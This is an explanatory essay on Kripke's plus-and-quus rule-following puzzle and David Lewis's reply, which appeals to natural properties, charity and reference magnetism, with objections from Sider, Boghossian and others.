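# David Lewis's answer to the plus and quus problem: natural properties and reference magnetism

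## The plus and quus problem, and what natural properties are

The plus and quus problem is a puzzle in the philosophy of language about what makes it true that a person means one thing by a word, and not something else that would also fit everything they have done with the word so far. The philosopher Saul Kripke set it out in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), and scholars still disagree about whether the argument is Wittgenstein's or Kripke's own. The main example is the word "plus". People who learnt arithmetic at school take themselves to mean addition by it, and the puzzle is to say what fact makes it true that they do.

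Most replies look for that fact in the speaker. David Lewis, in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), looked partly at addition itself, and answered that adding is a more natural thing to intend than its deviant rivals. "Natural" is a technical term, which Lewis used mostly for problems in metaphysics unrelated to arithmetic.

### Kripke's sceptic

In *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, Verheggen describes someone who has done many sums, but only with numbers smaller than 57. The figure is arbitrary, since everyone has done only finitely many sums and so has some such bound. Asked for 68 + 57, this person works it out and says 125. Kripke imagines a sceptic who objects that the answer should have been 5.

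The sceptic has no quarrel with the arithmetic. The suggestion is that the person has all along used "plus" for a different function, called quus or quaddition, which Kripke defines like this:

x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and x quus y = 5 otherwise.

Every sum the person has done so far fits quaddition as well as it fits addition. For example, 12 + 10 is 22 under both functions. The two functions first give different answers on a problem like 68 + 57. If the person meant quaddition in the past, then 5 is the answer that fits what they meant, and "125" is a mistake.

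Kripke grants that the hypothesis is wild and no doubt false, but if it is false, something must make it false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* separates two ways in which "125" can be correct. It is correct arithmetically because 125 is the sum of 68 and 57, whatever anyone means by their words. It is also correct as a reply to the question asked, provided that "plus" in that question stands for addition, and the dispute is only about whether it does.

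Kripke's sceptic argues that no fact amounts to a person's having meant addition, and not quaddition, by "plus" in the past. The puzzle is not about knowledge, because the sceptic grants the person perfect memory and faultless calculation, and allows any kind of fact as an answer, including facts about behaviour, private thoughts and brain states. If the sceptic is right, the person has not forgotten or overlooked anything, since there was never anything to know. Today's use of "plus" will be past use tomorrow, so if no fact settled what the person meant then, none settles it now. The same argument applies to words like "green" and "table". Kripke's Wittgenstein accepts that no such fact exists and tries to save ordinary talk of meaning by tying it to agreement within a community of speakers, whereas Lewis thought there is such a fact.

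What someone meant by "plus" is supposed to settle how they ought to answer new problems. A successful answer must therefore also identify a fact that shows why 125 is the right thing for them to say, not just that they will say it.

### Past answers, instructions and dispositions

The person's past answers cannot settle whether they meant addition or quaddition, because Kripke defined quaddition to agree with all of them. Doing more sums does not help, because if the person has added numbers up to a million, the sceptic can pick a function that differs from addition only for larger numbers.

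The problem remains even if the person learnt a general rule and not just a list of answers. Suppose the rule for adding x and y is to count out x marbles, count out y marbles, push the heaps together and count the lot. This rule covers numbers of any size, but it uses the word "count", and the person has counted only finitely many heaps. Perhaps by "count" they meant "quount", which could be the same as counting except that a heap made by joining two others gets the answer 5 if either of them had 57 marbles or more. In that case, they would be quadding when they followed the marble rule.

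More precise instructions run into the same difficulty. Guardo, in *Yet Another Skeptical Solution*, considers a person who once gave themselves the standard recursive definition of addition, which is x + 0 = x and x + s(y) = s(x + y), where s(y) is the number after y. This definition fixes the sum of every pair of numbers, but only if "0" and "s" have their usual meanings, and the sceptic can question those too. Any instruction is made of signs, and explaining those signs takes further signs. Guardo concludes that in at least some cases the solution must not refer to anything the speaker said or thought.

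That leaves dispositions, which philosophers have defended at more length than the other candidates. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, because it would break if dropped. In the same way, the person was disposed to say "125" before anyone asked for 68 + 57. So perhaps to mean addition by "plus" is just to be disposed to give the sum when asked. This is progress, since it rules out quaddition with a bound of 57, but Kripke has three objections.

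One objection is that a person's dispositions are finite too. Some numbers are so long that nobody could take them in before dying, so the person has no dispositions about them. We can then define a function that equals addition for all numbers small enough for the person to be disposed to add them, and gives 5 for the rest. This function fits the person's dispositions exactly as well as addition does. A defender may reply that the person would give the sum if they had a bigger brain and a much longer life. Kripke answers that nobody has any idea what such a creature would say. It might go mad, or start following a rule like quus. The defender can stipulate that the enlarged person would carry out their original intention with the big numbers and so give the correct sums, but this assumes that the original intention was to add, which is the point in dispute.

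People are also disposed to make mistakes. Imagine someone who reliably answers 10 to 6 + 5, 11 to 6 + 6 and 12 to 6 + 7. We would ordinarily say that they mean addition and are bad at it. But if their answers determine which function they mean, then they mean some other function and are computing it perfectly.

Kripke thought that nearly all the objections come down to the last one, that a disposition describes only what someone will say and does not make it the answer they ought to give. Philosophers have disputed all three objections, and the dispositional view still has defenders, among them Paul Horwich and Hannah Ginsborg. The objection from finitude looks the hardest to answer, because it relies only on the fact that people die and needs no premise about "ought". Lewis accepted that dispositions are not enough and added another reason. Faced with a big enough sum, a person might neither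 add nor quadd, but put the homework aside and complain that the problems are too hard.

Kripke considers several more candidates, including mental images, calculating machines, the simplicity of the hypothesis that people mean addition, and the idea that meaning addition is a basic state of mind that nothing further explains. He calls that last idea desperate, though perhaps irrefutable. In nearly all of these arguments, he treats addition and quaddition as equally good interpretations unless something about the speaker favors one. Lewis denied that they are equally good, and for that he needed a theory on which some properties are better than others, whatever anyone thinks of them.

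### Abundant properties and natural ones

For Lewis, a property is a class of possible things, and every such class is a property. The property of being a donkey is the class of all donkeys, including merely possible ones, and to have the property is to belong to the class. Relations are classes of pairs, triples and so on. Addition is the class of triples of numbers in which the third is the sum of the first two, and quaddition is another class of triples.

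In this scheme, the members of a class need not have anything to do with one another. Sider (2024), in *Crash Course on Naturalness*, gives the example of being a deer, a chair, or a coin in Sider's pocket. This counts as a property, and so do classes too miscellaneous for any language to describe. Properties in this sense are abundant, and most are gerrymandered.

On this view, properties are so abundant that any two things share a huge number of them, so sharing properties is not enough to make things resemble each other. Suppose there were only four things: two identical eggs, a battleship and a violin. They form sixteen classes, counting the empty one, and any two of them belong together to exactly four of those classes. So the eggs have as many properties in common as one egg has with the battleship. In Lewis's universe the numbers are infinite, but counting shared properties still cannot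 distinguish perfect duplicates from things that are utterly unlike.

Lewis therefore singled out a small minority of the abundant properties and called them natural. Sharing a natural property makes things resemble each other, and natural properties bear on what things can cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties* suggests "arbitrary" as a better opposite of "natural" than "artificial". It also stresses that the difference is meant to be objective, so a more natural property would still have been more natural if intelligent life had never existed. Lewis took his lead from the Australian philosopher D. M. Armstrong, who believed in universals, entities wholly present in each thing that has them. Lewis did not commit himself to universals, and was equally willing to treat naturalness or resemblance as a basic fact that nothing further explains.

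The stock example of an unnatural property comes from Nelson Goodman. An object is grue if and only if it is either green and first observed before the year 3000, or blue and not first observed before the year 3000. Every green thing observed so far is therefore also grue. An emerald examined last week and a blue sapphire first observed in 3001 are both grue, but that does not make them alike. Grue agrees with green in every case observed so far and differs later, just as quaddition agrees with addition in every case computed so far and differs in others. The sceptic can likewise ask what makes it true that people mean green by "green" and not grue.

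Some philosophers reject the whole distinction. They suspect that calling green more natural than grue projects human habits of sorting onto a world that contains no such ranking. Sider replies that the best argument for naturalness is its usefulness in philosophical theories, more than any intuition about examples. Lewis plainly had other uses for naturalness before he turned to Kripke's puzzle, which comes up only in the last three pages of his thirty-five-page paper. Earlier in the paper, he uses naturalness to explain what makes two things exact duplicates (they have the same perfectly natural properties, whatever their owners or locations) and what makes some regularities laws of nature. Laws, for Lewis, are the regularities in whichever true theory of the world best combines simplicity with information. But anyone who may invent vocabulary can make a theory simple. If "F" applies to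 all and only the things in worlds where some very complicated theory is true, that theory can be restated as "everything is F". Lewis ruled this out by requiring the theory's basic terms to stand for perfectly natural properties.

### Degrees of naturalness

Perfectly natural properties are the most fundamental ones, and Lewis expected physics to discover them: mass, charge and a few others. On his view, a full account of which things have which of these properties would describe the world completely. Hardly any everyday word stands for such a property, so a simple division into natural and unnatural would class cats, colours and sums as unnatural along with grue. Lewis therefore treated naturalness as a matter of degree. In *Putnam's Paradox* (1984), he ranked the silver things as a more natural class than the metal things, the metal things above the green things, and the green things above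 the grue things. He added that even the grue things are an elite class compared with the countless utterly miscellaneous ones.

Lewis held that less natural properties are connected to the perfectly natural ones by "chains of definability", and that longer chains mean less naturalness. In *On the Plurality of Worlds* (1986), he described a formal language whose only basic predicates stand for perfectly natural properties, with logical devices such as "and", "or" and "not" for building complex predicates out of them. A property's definitional length is the length of its shortest definition in that language, since any definition can be padded. The shorter this length, the more natural the property.

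An example adapted from Dorr and Hawthorne's *Naturalness* compares the property of having unit charge with the property of having unit charge or being part of a spoon. If unit charge is perfectly natural, one basic predicate defines it. Defining the second property takes that predicate, "or", and a definition of being part of a spoon in the vocabulary of fundamental physics. That definition would be enormous, because spoons may be silver, wood or plastic, and what makes them spoons depends a good deal on what people do with them. The second property is therefore far less natural, although everything with unit charge has it.

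It is much less clear that the measure works for the properties people ordinarily talk about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a worry that Sider raised in 1995: green and grue may both have only infinitely long definitions in terms of perfectly natural properties. They would then tie, because adding a clause about the year 3000 to an infinite definition does not make it longer. Sider has since become more optimistic that finite definitions exist. The encyclopedia's *Notes to Natural Properties* also mention that the ranking may depend on which logical devices the language contains, and it is not obvious that physics determines which ones to use. Ned Hall, Brian Rabern and Wolfgang Schwarz, in the encyclopedia's *The Natural/Non-Natural Distinction*, call it an entirely open question whether definitional length succeeds as an account of naturalness. Philosophers who work with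 naturalness mostly accept the measure as a rule of thumb.

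## Lewis's argument that adding wins by default

Lewis came to the plus and quus puzzle through the more general question of what gives a mental state its content, making it a belief or an intention about one thing rather than another. After discussing an argument by Hilary Putnam about what words refer to, he set language aside and started with thought. He hoped to explain afterwards what people's words mean, using their beliefs and desires about communication.

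### Fitting contents to causes and effects

Lewis assumed that we can identify a person's mental states, which are most likely brain states, by their causes and effects before we know what they are about. Things in front of the eyes cause some of these states, which cause others, and some states make the body move. Their causal roles also include what they would do in other circumstances and what they do in other creatures of the same kind. The problem is to say what makes one assignment of contents to these states correct.

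Part of the answer is that a state's content should fit its typical causes and effects. An intention to raise one's hand should typically cause the hand to go up. A state typically caused by round things in front of the eyes is a good candidate for the experience of seeing something round. Beliefs and desires should also cause the intentions they make sensible.

An interpretation can assign someone the wrong desires and still fit their behavior if it also assigns wrong beliefs that compensate. Someone who takes an umbrella out in the rain may want to stay dry and believe that umbrellas keep rain off, or may want to get wet and believe that umbrellas attract rain. Experience with umbrellas rules out the second interpretation, but Lewis argued that other perverse interpretations would survive any evidence the person could have.

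### Swapping worlds

He showed this with a simplified model, in which an interpretation consists of two functions, C and V. C gives a probability to each possible world, or complete way things might be, and represents what the person would believe before any evidence. V gives each world a number for how much the person would value it.

When the person gets evidence E, their beliefs become C(–/E), which drops the worlds that E rules out and scales up the probabilities of the rest. The value of an action is the average of V over the worlds where the person does it, weighted by these new probabilities. C and V rationalise an action if no alternative has a higher value. They fit the person if they rationalise what the person would do after every possible body of evidence. So fit already takes account of all the person's dispositions to act on evidence.

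*Lewisian Meaning without Naturalness* (Schwarz 2006) gives an example that fits the model. Mary orders mushroom soup. In one world the soup stays soup. In another it turns into a kangaroo whenever nobody is observing it, and we can add that it always turns back before anyone looks. Mary has the same evidence and behaves the same way in both worlds, so the worlds are equivalent in Lewis's sense. The numbers below are made up, and the probabilities assume that she orders the soup.

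| World | Sensible C | Sensible V | Perverse C | Perverse V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The soup stays soup | 0.9 | 10 | 0.1 | 0 |
| The soup becomes a kangaroo when unobserved | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 10 |

The perverse interpretation swaps the two worlds' probabilities and values. The probabilities still add up to 1, and ordering the soup still has a value of 9, since 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 equals 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 10. If ordering salad is worth 7, soup is the better choice on both interpretations. New evidence can't favor either one, because anything Mary could observe is compatible with both worlds or with neither. So the two interpretations fit equally well, but on the ordinary one Mary expects and wants ordinary soup, while on the perverse one she is nearly sure, and hopes, that her soup will become a kangaroo behind her back.

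Asking Mary what she wants doesn't help, because her answer is more behaviour and is the same in both worlds. As Schwarz points out, she might believe that "ordinary mushroom soup" means the kind that turns into a kangaroo. Weatherson, in *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning*, applies the same method to grue by pairing each world where all emeralds are green with the nearest world where all emeralds are grue, and swapping their numbers. Behaviour that fitted a strong belief that all emeralds are green now fits an equally strong belief that they are all grue.

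Lewis called his simplifications "dire". Among other things, the model leaves out intentions, changes in basic values and the limits of people's logical ability. He conjectured, but did not prove, that a fuller model would allow similar swaps. Omitting intentions looks awkward, since the puzzle about "plus" is partly about what someone intends. But Kripke's sceptic had separately argued that a person's past answers, instructions and dispositions all fit quadding, so the claim that fit is not enough does not depend on this model alone.

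### Charity and natural contents

Lewis added principles of charity to exclude the perverse interpretations. Other things equal, a correct interpretation assigns people the beliefs and desires that would be reasonable for someone who has lived their life. Reasonable beliefs may be false, for example if the person has lived among elaborate deceptions. Mary's life has given her no reason to expect kangaroos, so charity favours the sensible interpretation.

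Lewis needed natural properties here. He held that charity attributes to people a bias toward believing that things are green rather than grue, and toward wanting a long life rather than a long life unless one was born on a Monday, in which case a life lasting an even number of weeks. More generally, severely unnatural properties are less eligible as contents of beliefs and desires. Weatherson explains the connection by the fact that it takes more evidence to reasonably believe that all emeralds are grue than that they are all green. Someone who has seen many green emeralds may have enough evidence for the belief about green but too little for the belief about grue, so the charitable interpretation is that they believe the emeralds are green.

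Schwarz doubts that charity needs naturalness. People do not normally have a basic desire for a saucer of mud, yet mud is hardly less natural than mushroom soup, so at least some of charity has nothing to do with naturalness. Perhaps the rest does not need it either, if our ordinary understanding of people includes the principle that they do not believe in soup that becomes a kangaroo. This is plausible for soup, but there are infinitely many functions like quaddition, with different bounds and different deviant answers. A separate principle against each of them would not explain why they are all ruled out and addition is not, whereas Lewis's general principle at least offers an explanation.

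### Going on in the same way

For Lewis, contents are properties that people believe, want or intend themselves to have. To intend to add is to intend to have the property of adding. The question is then why someone doing arithmetic intends to add rather than quadd.

Lewis began with what he called the naive solution. Adding means going on in the same way when the numbers get big, while quadding means doing something different. Nothing in the person amounts to an intention to do different things in different cases, so the person intends to add.

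Lewis thought that this was correct, but that it needed support. The sceptic can ask what counts as "the same way", since someone who gives 5 for every big sum is also doing the same thing throughout, namely quadding. Lewis therefore needed an objective sense in which cases of adding are all alike and cases of quadding are not, and his theory of natural properties was meant to supply it. Adding is not perfectly natural, as having unit charge might be, and quadding is not perfectly unnatural. But quadding is "worse by a disjunction", because it consists in giving the sum if the numbers are small or giving 5 if they are not. That makes it less natural, and so less eligible as something to intend. Whether adding really is more natural is a further question, but if it is, the argument goes as follows:

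1. A person intends whatever the best interpretation of their states says they intend, and the best interpretation is the one that does best on fit and charity together.
2. The person's states fit an intention to add and an intention to quadd equally well.
3. Other things equal, charity favours the more natural content.
4. Adding is more natural than quadding.
5. Nothing else about the person favours quadding.
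6. So the person intends to add.

Kripke's sceptic spent most of the argument trying to establish premise 2. Lewis found it ironic that this had seemed a threat, because on his view addition, the more natural content, wins by default if nothing points either way, and quaddition would need positive support.

### How to quadd on purpose

People can still intend to quadd, despite the presumption in favour of adding. Lewis imagined someone who already means addition by "addition" and quaddition by "quaddition", and who decides it would be fun to tease the philosophers by quadding from now on. This person intends to quadd. Their decision is hard to reconcile with an intention to add, and that can be enough to outweigh the presumption.

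Lewis gave no numbers, but some illustrative scores show how this works. Suppose an interpretation gets up to 10 points for fit and loses 1 point if it involves adding or 2 if it involves quadding. For an ordinary person, both interpretations fit perfectly, so adding wins by 9 to 8. Once the person has declared a plan to quadd, the fit of adding drops to 6, so quadding wins by 8 to 5. This holds whether or not the person ever meets a sum big enough for the two functions to differ.

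The same scoring suggests how Lewis could answer two of Kripke's objections to explaining meaning by dispositions. Quaddition with a bound too high for anyone to reach fits a person's dispositions as well as addition does, but it loses because it is less natural. Someone who often forgets to carry is disposed to give answers that fit some strange function better than addition. If that function is unnatural enough, they still mean addition and are making mistakes. All of this depends on how much naturalness counts compared with fit, which Lewis did not say. If quadding lost 6 points instead of 2, adding would win by 5 to 4 even after the person had declared their plan. Lewis needed naturalness to count enough to break ties and to class ordinary errors as errors, but not so much that people couldn't quadd if they wanted to.

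### A constitutive constraint

The score could be misunderstood as a method for guessing what people think. Lewis meant it as an account of what having a content consists in, and so he called the presumption in favour of natural contents a constitutive constraint. He rejected three other ways of taking it:

- as a psychological discovery that people happen to think mostly about fairly natural properties;
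- as advice to assume this about one another even without evidence;
- as a theory that properties are natural because people happen to think about them.

Lewis thought that all three mistakenly assumed that something other than naturalness could settle what people's thoughts are about, so that how natural those contents are would be a further question. He argued that without naturalness there would be too few constraints to settle the contents.

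Lewis compared contents with laws of nature. On his theory of laws, it is no coincidence that laws belong to a simple and informative theory of the world, just as it is no coincidence that the winner of a race was fast. Likewise, a content just is what a high-scoring interpretation assigns, and naturalness is part of what makes the score high.

This also separates Lewis's answer from one that Kripke had already rejected, that addition is the simpler hypothesis about what the person meant. Simplicity may help us choose between hypotheses about a fact, but the sceptic denies that there is any fact about what the person meant. Reiland (2024) says in *Rule-Following II* that Lewis turns an epistemological thesis into a metaphysical one. For Lewis, the greater naturalness of addition is part of what makes it true that the person meant it.

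### Does Lewis just stipulate the answer?

One might object that Lewis chose his rules to get the answer he wanted. Addition wins because the rules favour natural contents, but quaddition would have won under some other rules. Schwarz makes a similar complaint about using naturalness to choose the correct grammar for a language. If we may stipulate that the correct grammar is the one with the most natural meanings, why not the one with the second-most natural, or the least?

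The best reply is that Lewis had other reasons for believing in natural properties and for giving simplicity a similar role. In a draft of *Eligibility and Inscrutability*, Williams (2005) argues that the proposal is not ad hoc and follows from three independently motivated ideas, although he finds severe limitations in it. Weatherson notes that Williams connects Lewis's preference for natural interpretations with his preference for simple laws.

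Weatherson adds that everyone needs some ranking of properties to learn from experience. All the emeralds we have seen are green, but they are also grue, and they have similar made-up properties that would make the next emerald red or purple. If none of these properties were better than the others for prediction, our evidence would support every colour equally, and we could never learn anything about the unobserved. This is a strong argument for having a ranking, but Weatherson doubts that it is the same ranking Lewis used in metaphysics. Colours are easy to make predictions about, yet they are not central to the laws of nature. The property of being in a world where all emeralds are green also does little to make things alike, since everything in such a world has it, from emeralds to battleships.

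Even so, Lewis needed the extra premise that natural properties are more eligible to be thought about. His main argument for it was that nobody has any idea how to solve the problem of interpretation if all properties are equally eligible. That is a good reason to take the premise seriously, but it would be much weaker if someone found another solution, such as an improved theory of dispositions.

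### Why the person ought to answer 125

Lewis's argument does not explicitly address Kripke's further demand for a fact that shows why the person ought to say "125". But Lewis could give a fairly simple reply, that if the person intends to add, answering "5" to 68 + 57 fails to carry out that intention. Kripke's own claim was also conditional on an intention, since he said that a person who intends to accord with their past meaning should answer "125". Lawson (2025), in *Kripkenstein's Monster*, reports a similar reply by Jared Warren in defense of dispositional accounts, that we should first explain what makes an answer correct and then let the "ought" follow from that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) lists Anandi Hattiangadi and Åsa Wikforss among the philosophers who deny that meaning is normative in any stronger sense.

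A more difficult objection concerns guidance. Kripke thought a person who adds is guided by what they mean, unlike someone who calls out numbers at random. According to Reiland, Carla Merino-Rajme objected in 2015 that facts about naturalness cannot guide anyone, because people have no access to them from the first-person point of view. Lawson agrees, but allows that natural properties might explain why "5" is the wrong answer.

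Reiland accepts that naturalness cannot guide people, but replies that only the use of words needs guidance. We normally use words intentionally, and doing anything intentionally already requires thoughts with content. If every thought needed an earlier thought to guide it, no one could begin thinking. Since Lewis was mainly explaining the content of thoughts, the objection would not apply to him.

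This reply seems right about thought in general, but people do sums intentionally. Lewis could say that the person's intention to add guides them, and that naturalness only helps make it an intention to add. People can follow an intention without knowing what gives it its content. But his account does not require anything in the person's awareness to distinguish adding from quadding, so it will not satisfy anyone who thinks guidance requires this.

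### Can physical facts settle which rule something follows?

In *A New Problem for Naturalizing Logico-Mathematical Knowledge?*, Ramos-Díaz (2026) uses a puzzle like Kripke's to argue against physicalism, the view that everything is physical. He describes a simple circuit that sends out as many voltage pulses as it receives, up to ten, and sends out none if it receives more. We might say that the circuit computes the identity function, which returns whatever number it is given, but malfunctions above ten. Or we might say that it works perfectly and computes "quidentity", which returns the same number up to ten and 0 above that.

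Ramos-Díaz argues that the circuit's physical properties cannot rule out either description. Saying that the circuit would compute identity if it operated normally does not help, because what counts as normal depends on which function it is supposed to compute. Nothing can follow two incompatible rules at once, so he concludes that nothing follows a mathematical rule solely because of its physical properties. Since people do follow such rules, he infers that physicalism is false.

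Lewis could accept much of this. He agreed that facts about a thinker's states are not enough when we treat all contents as equally eligible. But Ramos-Díaz also applies his argument to the weaker claim that there can be no difference in the rules things follow without a physical difference, and Lewis can defend that claim. If addition is more natural than quaddition, it is so for everyone and, on the usual view, necessarily. The same ranking would then apply to the same states in two people who were physically alike, with the same surroundings and the same kind of history, so they would intend the same thing. Ramos-Díaz does not answer this objection.

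Lewis's principles of charity do not apply to the circuit itself, because it has no beliefs or desires to interpret as reasonable. His 1983 argument therefore does not settle which function the circuit computes.

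## Whether addition is more natural or simpler than quaddition

Lewis's one stated reason for ranking adding above quadding is that quadding is "worse by a disjunction". If that ranking were wrong, or if numerical functions had no objective ranking, his argument would fail even if the rest of it were right.

### Numbers built from sets

In *Naturalness, Intrinsicality, and Duplication*, Sider (1993) argued that numerical functions have no ranking by naturalness if numbers are sets. Mathematicians can build the numbers out of sets in many ways. Ernst Zermelo took 0 to be the empty set and each later number to be the set whose only member is the number before it, so 2 is {{∅}}. John von Neumann took each number to be the set of all smaller numbers, so 2 is {∅, {∅}}. Both constructions give the same arithmetic, and nothing seems to make one of these sets, rather than the other, the number 2.

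Addition is then a different class of triples on each construction. This is usually harmless, since, as Sider points out, a linguist can treat the meaning of "taller than" as a class of ordered pairs without caring how the pairs are constructed, as long as the right sentences come out true. But Lewis understood naturalness as an objective feature that some classes have and others lack. So we have to ask which of these classes has it, and Sider rejects three answers.

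Suppose one way of constructing functions as classes is privileged, and a function is natural if the class it is identified with on that construction is natural. The choice of construction is a convention, so whether people mean addition by "plus" would also be a matter of convention.

Suppose instead that a function is natural if its class is natural on at least one construction of the numbers. Sider imagines building the numbers in von Neumann's way, but swapping the sets for 2 and 17. The class that is addition on von Neumann's construction relates his 1 and 1 to his 2. The set he uses for 2 is 17 on the new construction, so the same class is now a function on which 1 + 1 = 17. It also gives 18 for 2 + 1 and 3 for 17 + 1, although 3 + 4 is still 7. This bizarre function would be as natural as addition on this definition.

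The last possibility is that a class is natural only relative to a construction. We then have to say what a construction is, and there are again many equally good candidates. Zermelo's method could be a function from positions in a sequence to sets. It could also be a function that takes a position and a set and gives 1 if they match and 0 if they don't, or one that gives "true" and "false" instead. The original question then arises again for these functions.

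Sider's bizarre function poses little problem for anyone who has worked out 1 + 1, but a sceptic can swap larger numbers. Someone who has only added numbers below 57 has never reached a sum above 112, so swapping 125 and 126 gives a function that fits all their past answers but gives 126 for 68 + 57. Relabelling the numbers cannot turn addition into quaddition, because adding 1 to different numbers always gives different sums, however the numbers are relabelled, whereas 57 quus 1 and 58 quus 1 are both 5. So even if every relabelled version of addition were natural, addition could still be more natural than quaddition. The sceptic would then just use a relabelled version of addition instead of quaddition.

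### Basic numbers, or adding as something people do

Sider allows that the objection fails if numbers are basic entities and not sets. Lewis could accept this, but his theory would be less economical because it would need numbers as well as possible things and classes of them. He would still have to explain how a relation among numbers can be natural. Boghossian (2015), in *Is (Determinate) Meaning a Naturalistic Phenomenon?*, sees no obvious notion that covers both natural functions and the natural properties that matter to similarity and laws. Two things with the same mass are alike in a way that affects what they cause. It is hard to see how the triples (2, 3, 5) and (10, 4, 14) could be alike in that sense.

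Sider also leaves open a solution that applies naturalness to something other than numerical functions. He reads Lewis as calling the plus function natural, but in the key passage Lewis compares instances of adding with instances of quadding. Adding is a property of people, and which people have it does not depend on how we construct the numbers. Whichever set we use as 125, writing "125" after "68 + 57" gives the sum and writing "5" does not. The naturalness of the class of people who add therefore need not be conventional.

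That deals with the charge of convention, but it doesn't show that people who add are more alike than people who quadd. A child counting on fingers and an accountant using a calculator have little in common physically, though both get the sum. If that is how they are alike, we still need to know what is natural about sums.

Lewis could try to describe sums without treating numbers as objects. "There are exactly two marbles" means that there is a marble, and a different marble, and no others. Adding could then mean giving the numeral for the heap we would get by combining two heaps. This covers heaps of every size, while quadding needs an exception for heaps of 57 or more. Lewis did not work this out, and it assumes that naturalness should be measured using logical words such as "and", "all" and "same". Williams (2011), in *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility*, notes that Lewis's measure makes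 the logical devices in the language of definition maximally natural, although they are not on the list of perfectly natural properties. That gives Lewis a partial reply to Boghossian, since arithmetic could get its naturalness from logic rather than physics.

Merino-Rajme's objection about guidance does not turn on any of this, since it would apply even if addition were clearly more natural.

### Simplicity as evidence and as part of the fact

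Perhaps addition is better just because it is simpler, whether or not cases of adding resemble each other. Kripke rejected this because he thought we can use simplicity to choose between hypotheses, but not to work out what the hypotheses are. Physicists prefer the simpler of two theories about electrons because they cannot see electrons directly, and a being who could see them would not need to consider simplicity. According to the sceptic, a being who could see everything about the person would still find nothing that made one hypothesis true and the other false.

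But if simplicity is part of what makes the hypothesis true, as naturalness is for Lewis, the all-seeing being could work out what the person meant by seeing which of the two interpretations was simpler. Williams finds this use of simplicity in Lewis's work as early as 1975, before Lewis believed in natural properties. Lewis held that the correct grammar for a language is the best one by our usual standards. Williams says one advantage of this view is that it explains why those standards are a good guide to the truth about meaning.

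The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a related worry about self-knowledge. People know what they mean by "plus" without inferring it from the simplest account of their past behaviour, and we normally take their word for it. This authority is hard to explain if simplicity or naturalness settles what they mean. Lewis could reply that whatever makes a person's use of "plus" about addition also makes their thought "by 'plus' I mean addition" about addition, so the thought is true without any inference. This would explain why people are usually right about what they mean, though it wouldn't help them refute the sceptic.

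### Which definition is shorter?

If simplicity is part of what makes an interpretation correct, we need an objective way to measure it, and the obvious one is to compare definitions. The standard definition of addition takes two lines, x + 0 = x and x + S(y) = S(x + y), where S(y) is the number after y. We can define quaddition in the same vocabulary by keeping both lines and adding a third for the exception at 57. The third line also needs a definition of "less than" and names for 57 and 5. Quaddition therefore looks more complicated, as Lewis said. It also gives 5 whenever either number is 57 or more, which loses information because we cannot recover the sums from its answers.

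Other rivals keep all the information. Let # be a function that overshoots by 1 once either number reaches 57:

x # y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and x + y + 1 otherwise.

So 68 # 57 is 126. But someone who starts with # can define addition just as easily:

x + y = x # y if x and y are both less than 57, and (x # y) − 1 otherwise.

Each definition adds one exception to the other function. Addition is simpler if the starting vocabulary contains + but not #, but it needs the exception if the vocabulary contains # but not +. Goodman made the same argument with colours. Things are "bleen" if they are blue and first observed before the year 3000, or green and not first observed before then. Green things are then the grue ones first observed before 3000 and the bleen ones not first observed before then.

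Boghossian notes that we could set up the whole puzzle with "successor" in place of "plus". This is a problem for a defender of addition, who might say that we should start from S because # then needs exceptions. Let S* be the same as S, except that it runs 124, 126, 125, 127 where S runs 124, 125, 126, 127. If we put S* for S in the standard definition, we get the function from earlier with 125 and 126 swapped, which gives 126 for 68 + 57. (If the person has counted that far, the sceptic can use larger numbers.) The two definitions now match symbol for symbol, so their length can't favour addition unless S is a better starting point than S*.

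### What the invariance theorem guarantees

Computer scientists have a general measure of this kind. The Kolmogorov complexity of a function is the length of the shortest program that computes it. This depends on the programming language, but the invariance theorem limits how much. For any two general-purpose languages A and B, there is a constant c such that, for every computable function f,

|K_A(f) − K_B(f)| ≤ c,

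where K_A(f) is the complexity of f in language A. The proof is that we can write an interpreter for A in B, and another for B in A. Putting the right interpreter in front of a program translates it, so c need be no longer than the longer interpreter. It stays the same however complicated f is.

The theorem matters most for very complicated things. If one function is more complex than another in A by more than 2c, it is also more complex in B. But addition and the rivals considered here are all simple. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that addition takes 100 bits in A, # takes 130, and c is 200. Addition could then take 180 bits in B and # only 20, consistent with the theorem. A language with # as a built-in command is a legitimate programming language, and no single constant works for every pair of languages.

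This theory partly supports Lewis. For any given length, only finitely many programs are shorter, so in every language addition is simpler than all but finitely many of its infinitely many rivals. But the sceptic needs only one rival that is at least as simple as addition.

*The Simplest Hypothesis* (Harman 1988) discusses a similar difficulty in fitting curves to data. Suppose that Y is 2, 6, 8 and 18 when X is 1, 3, 4 and 9. The obvious hypothesis is that Y is twice X, but any other hypothesis that fits the data could be written as a single symbol, so we can't find the simplest by counting symbols. Lewis's predicate F similarly lets us state any theory briefly, which is why he required a theory's basic terms to stand for perfectly natural properties.

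Lewis therefore could not use simplicity in place of naturalness, because his measure of simplicity already depends on which vocabulary is natural. Whether S is a better starting point than S* is another question about naturalness, and the description in terms of heaps helps answer it. Putting one more marble on a heap of 124 makes a heap of 125, and S* needs an exception at that point. The sceptic can also reinterpret the numeral "125", but this adds another exception. This is a reasonable case for addition, provided that the logical words used to describe heaps are privileged.

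### Regularity and dispositions

James Shaw's 2023 answer keeps Lewis's idea of going on in the same way but drops the metaphysics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Shaw's claim that addition is "the most regular and uniform continuation" of our clearly good uses of "plus". These are everyday notions, and S* is plainly irregular by everyday standards, so Shaw's view gives the right result. But these are the standards of people who already count with S, and a sceptic will want to know why those standards settle the matter.

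Jared Warren's *Killing Kripkenstein's Monster* (2020) relies on dispositions rather than simplicity. On Warren's account, people mean addition if they are stably disposed to give the sum in the overwhelming majority of normal situations. A situation is normal if nothing interferes with their thinking, as drink or exhaustion would. The disposition is stable if the ratio of wrong answers to right ones tends towards zero as they answer more questions. Reiland explains that Warren handles very long numbers by building complex dispositions out of simple ones. For example, someone who can add two digits, carry and move one column to the left can do each step of a sum of any length, even if they would die before finishing it.

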